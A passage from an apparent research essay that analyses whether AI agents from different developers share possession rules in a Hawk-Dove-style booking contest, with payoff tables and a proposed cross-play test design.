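| **Player 1 accepts only B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If one developer's agent is flexible, the other developer does best with a rigid one, and vice versa, so the choice between them has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Making agents flexible moves the contest from who gets the slot to whose agent is designed to be rigid, and there may be no visible order of arrival to settle that.

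### When one developer's agents are usually the owners

The two ownership conventions no longer treat both sides equally if one developer's agents usually arrive first, perhaps because they have faster connections or their developer entered the market earlier.

Suppose its agents are the owners in 80 percent of contests with a rival's agents. As in the earlier example, the prize is worth 5 to an owner and 3 to a newcomer. The average payoffs under three possible rules are:

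| Rule | Incumbents' developer | Rival developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-keeps | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Shared coin | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Intruder-takes | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Owner-keeps gives the two developers 4 and 1, the same payoffs as when both players choose B in Stastny and colleagues' game. It also has the highest total, so the incumbents' developer can defend it on utilitarian grounds. The rival can reply that the coin is fairer, because it gives the worse-off side 1.7 instead of 1.

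If each developer trains its agents on its own preferred rule, the agents fail to coordinate whenever the coin favours the agent that doesn't own the slot. In 40 percent of contests, an incumbent's agent owns the slot and refuses to give way to a rival's agent that has won the toss, so they collide. In another 10 percent, the rival's agent owns the slot and gives way because it lost the toss, but the incumbent's agent also yields, so the slot stays empty.

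Suppose a collision gives each agent an even chance of winning, and the loser's payoff is −8. The incumbents' developer then averages 1.4 and the rival averages −0.5. In this stand-off, the incumbents' developer does 0.9 worse than it would by accepting the other side's rule, and the rival does 1.5 worse. The rival therefore has more reason to give way, and the incumbents' developer has more reason to train agents that accept only owner-keeps.

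Two companies could therefore end up sharing the owner-keeps rule because one of them would be hurt less by a stand-off. The result would depend on who the usual incumbents are and how harmful a collision is. A rival that couldn't sustain a stand-off might still press for claims to lapse sooner, which would give its agents more chances to take possession without challenging the rule itself.

### A direct test

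Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether agents from different developers share possession rules. Two collections of games for language models come close. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a one-round Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a conflict cost of 6, and *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes the similar game of Chicken. Both use the game to measure how readily a model escalates or gives way. To test for a possession convention, researchers would have to tell both agents which of them arrived first and see whether that changes their choices.

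A suitable test could use the booking contest. Both agents see the same log of requests, and each decides privately whether to take the slot or yield. The software must not enforce a lock, because then any two agents would appear to share a rule. The researchers would run a standard version, in which the log shows that one agent came first, and three variations:

- In the reversed version, the other agent came first and everything else stays the same.
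- In the renamed version, the log shows the same order but neutral terms replace words such as "first", "owner" and "booked".
- In the removed version, the log contains no information about order.

An agent's choices across these versions would show what it relies on. The table compares each variation with the standard version.

| Variation | Agent that uses the order itself | Agent that relies on the wording | Agent that uses another cue, such as names |
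|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Switches its choice | Switches its choice | Makes the same choice |
| Renamed | Makes the same choice | May change its choice | Makes the same choice |
| Removed | Has no basis for a role | Has no basis for a role | Makes the same choice |

The researchers should assign names and positions in the log at random, so that these don't happen to coincide with order of arrival.

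For each agent, they would then estimate the probability of taking the slot when it is first and when it is second. Call these a₁ and a₂ for agent A, and b₁ and b₂ for agent B. If each agent is first half the time, the probability that exactly one of them takes the slot is

½ [a₁(1 − b₂) + (1 − a₁)b₂ + a₂(1 − b₁) + (1 − a₂)b₁]

This value is 1 if both agents follow owner-keeps or both follow intruder-takes, 0 if they follow opposite rules, and one half if both ignore the order and each takes the slot half the time. A cross-play matrix lists this value for every pair of developers.

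The formula also reduces the number of trials needed. In a single round with private choices, an agent's decision can't depend on what its partner does, so the researchers can test each agent separately and calculate the matrix from the results. Testing fifteen models in two roles and four versions of the contest, with 50 trials of each combination, would require 6,000 decisions.

The fifteen models should include several from each developer. If one company's models disagree with each other as often as they disagree with a rival's, the conventions differ by model rather than by developer. For agents trained from scratch, separate training runs would serve the same purpose. Every pair must also face the same contests, because Subramanian and colleagues' figures show how much a raw comparison can mislead.

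The agents shouldn't know which developer made their partner. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that, in most cases, models playing Chicken gave way about 90 percent of the time, and that telling them how similar the other agent was raised this to 100 percent in most cases. If both agents always gave way, the slot would stay empty. A separate version could reveal the partner's developer to test whether agents follow different rules with partners from their own developer.

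Agents could adapt to each other over repeated contests, so testing these would require real pairings. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) offers a template from a game in which agents contribute towards a common target. Every pair of models plays together, and the seats rotate so that each model occupies every position equally often. Some games also include partners with fixed scripts. In the booking contest, scripted partners could always take the slot, always yield it, or follow one of the two ownership rules. If an agent adapted to both rules but also yielded to a partner that always takes the slot, its flexibility would leave it open to exploitation.

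The last part of the test would cover disputed cases. In some contests, one agent would send its request first but the other's would arrive first. In others, the owner would have left its booking unpaid for one minute, ten minutes or a day. These delays would show how long a booking must go unpaid before each agent treats the claim as lapsed, either by starting to take the slot as a newcomer or by ceasing to defend it as the owner.
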